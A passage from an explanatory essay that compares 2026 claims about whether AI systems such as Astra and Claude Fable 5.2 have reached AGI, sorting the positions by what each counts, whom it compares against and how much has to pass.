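Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, implied an even stricter rule. He told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and he expected people to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. His prediction is probably right, but using it as a test of AGI lets one small failure outweigh everything else. Many adults would fail the test too, since plenty of eight-year-olds can beat their parents at a memory game or pick up a new video game faster.

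Rebecca Johnson didn't believe that Astra had achieved AGI either, arguing that there is no stable definition to judge it against. That is a better reason to think nobody can tell whether Astra has achieved AGI than to think it hasn't.

AGI Society assessed Astra against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game to the Wozniak coffee test, which requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. It published the results in a table, without a rule for combining them. If AGI required passing every test, a system would need a robot body. A chatbot would have qualified years ago if one pass were enough. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which is about originality, the table cites evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra.

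### Those who say AGI is here, or almost

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They conclude that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy site Daily Nous).

Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their approach as collecting increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another's intelligence. The first of three levels requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold medals in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They judge that the best language models have reached the first two levels and that AGI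 doesn't require the third.

This works more like a count rule than a minimum, because the second level requires strength in several fields, not all of them. The comment argues that many features of human thinking are not essential to general intelligence. The case of H.M., who kept his intelligence after losing the ability to form new memories, fits this view well. The approach is less useful for deciding whether a system could replace a person, since it can leave out an ability the work depends on.

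In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser reports a still more generous standard from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who dates AGI to the first large language models. He separates breadth from skill, so the clumsiness of those models doesn't count against their generality, just as a pocket calculator's superhuman arithmetic doesn't make it general. On this view, language opens up an open-ended range of tasks, and a model can call on other software where it is weak, so a low score in another ability hardly matters.

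Musser also talked to two researchers who helped to establish AGI as a field. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and with far less computing power. Ben Goertzel finds Astra useful but without a creative spark. Their views imply a non-compensatory rule, since neither researcher suggests that Astra's other strengths could make up for what it lacks. But their objections concern efficiency and creativity, neither of which is among the ten domains of the AGI Score.

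Forrester concludes that AGI has arrived but is "barely competent". Forrester's three criteria are learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It finds that Astra builds tools well, collaborates unreliably, and learns during a session but loses what it learned afterward. Forrester still passes Astra on learning, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues would give the same behavior zero for memory storage. Both require every ability on their lists and agree on what the system does, so the difference comes from where they set the pass mark.

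### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, gives one of the clearer definitions of AGI, as a system that would be as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. The first "most" sets the reference group and the second sets a count rule. The definition leaves out physical work and dealing with people, and Mollick points out that it therefore leaves out most actual jobs.

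Mollick, a professor at Wharton, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on several projects. It turned a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console on the first attempt, without public instructions. When Mollick asked it to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read public agendas from 201 local governments to build a newsletter for equipment sales representatives. The plan would have impressed Mollick if a team of MBA students had produced it, but he stopped before the launch, so the test doesn't show whether Fable could run the business.

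It also rebuilt a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a childish game. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it but detected none of them on its own.

Mollick concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Under a strict reading of the definition, though, Fable qualifies if it beats most experts at 60% of tasks, however badly it does at the rest. Mollick's hesitation makes more sense if each task is judged by a stricter rule. The score would still count whole tasks, but one serious flaw, such as weak judgment, could fail an otherwise excellent project.

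A chart of the AGI Score's ten domains might not show this kind of jaggedness. None of the domains covers taste or noticing one's own mistakes, so a system could score 100% and still produce a dull website.

### An attempt to adjudicate

The June 2026 paper by Aguilera Briones takes the argument that outperforming a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks makes current systems AGI, and tests it against six positions on what AGI is:

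| What the position counts | Result for the argument |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Certified |
| Levels of breadth and skill | Not certified |
| Psychometric profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not certified |
| Efficiency at learning new skills (ARC) | Not certified |
| Replacing human labor | Undecided without evidence from the labor market |
| Nothing, because the term is too unclear | No verdict |

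The position that validates the argument gets low grades on two of Aguilera Briones's own criteria. It does poorly on generality because whoever makes the claim can choose the tasks, and on the comparison group because "human" could mean anyone from a median adult to a specialist.

Aguilera Briones grades each definition as low, partial or high on five criteria and refuses to combine the grades, arguing that a single number would hide the disagreements. Others give the same reason for publishing an AI system's profile without a total.

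Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may change the rule. These questions help explain why a company's announcement, even if true, can't serve as a public standard, though they don't show whether a definition is right. Aguilera Briones adds that the best definition depends on its purpose. One used to trigger safety measures should allow some false alarms, but one used to settle contracts or regulation shouldn't.

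### Sorting the disagreements

This table sets out the standard behind each position, as far as its holder has given one:

| Position | Verdict | What counts | Compared with | How much has to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, April 2026 | 70–80% there | Intellectual tasks on a computer | People in general | Almost all |
| Brockman, September 2026 | Here | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
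| Huang, March 2026 | Here | Creating a $1 billion company | Not stated | One test |
| Huang, September 2026 | Here | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| ARC Prize | Not claimed | Any skill a person can acquire | How efficiently people learn | All |
| Walsh | Doubtful | All human cognitive abilities | People, including children | All |
| Marcus, in the bet | Not here | Ten tasks | Ordinary adults to the most capable | Eight |
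| Forrester | Here, barely | Learning, collaboration, tool-building | Not stated | All three, at a low level |
| Chen and colleagues | Here | Levels of evidence | Ordinary people and experts | Two levels of three |
| Mollick | Almost | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most experts | Most |

Few of these people disagree only about the rule. Walsh requires "all" and Mollick "most", but they also disagree about whose performance AI must match and whether tasks away from a computer count. Changing only Mollick's "most" to "all" would change the verdict from "almost" to a clear no. If Walsh accepted "most", the answer could still be no, because many human abilities involve other people or the physical world.

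Some disagreements are about facts, and better tests could settle them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimized prompts. Nobody knows whether Fable could have run Mollick's business. A complete profile of either model's abilities would narrow these disagreements, even if everyone kept their own definition of AGI.

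Others are about what belongs to the system. Suppose a model scores 95 in nine domains, and its score for memory storage is 10 without its notes and 60 with them:

| Rule | Notes don't count | Notes count |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80 in most domains | Pass | Pass |
| At least 80 in eight of ten | Pass | Pass |
| Average of at least 90 | Fail (86.5) | Pass (91.5) |
| At least 50 in every domain | Fail | Pass |
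| Average above 95 | Fail | Fail |
| At least 80 in every domain | Fail | Fail |

If two people both require 50 in every domain, they would disagree about this model only over whether the notes count, so arguing about compensation wouldn't help them. People who agree that the notes count could still disagree if one requires an average of 90 and the other requires 80 in every domain. Neither question matters under the count rules at the top of the table, because those rules let the model fail at memory altogether.
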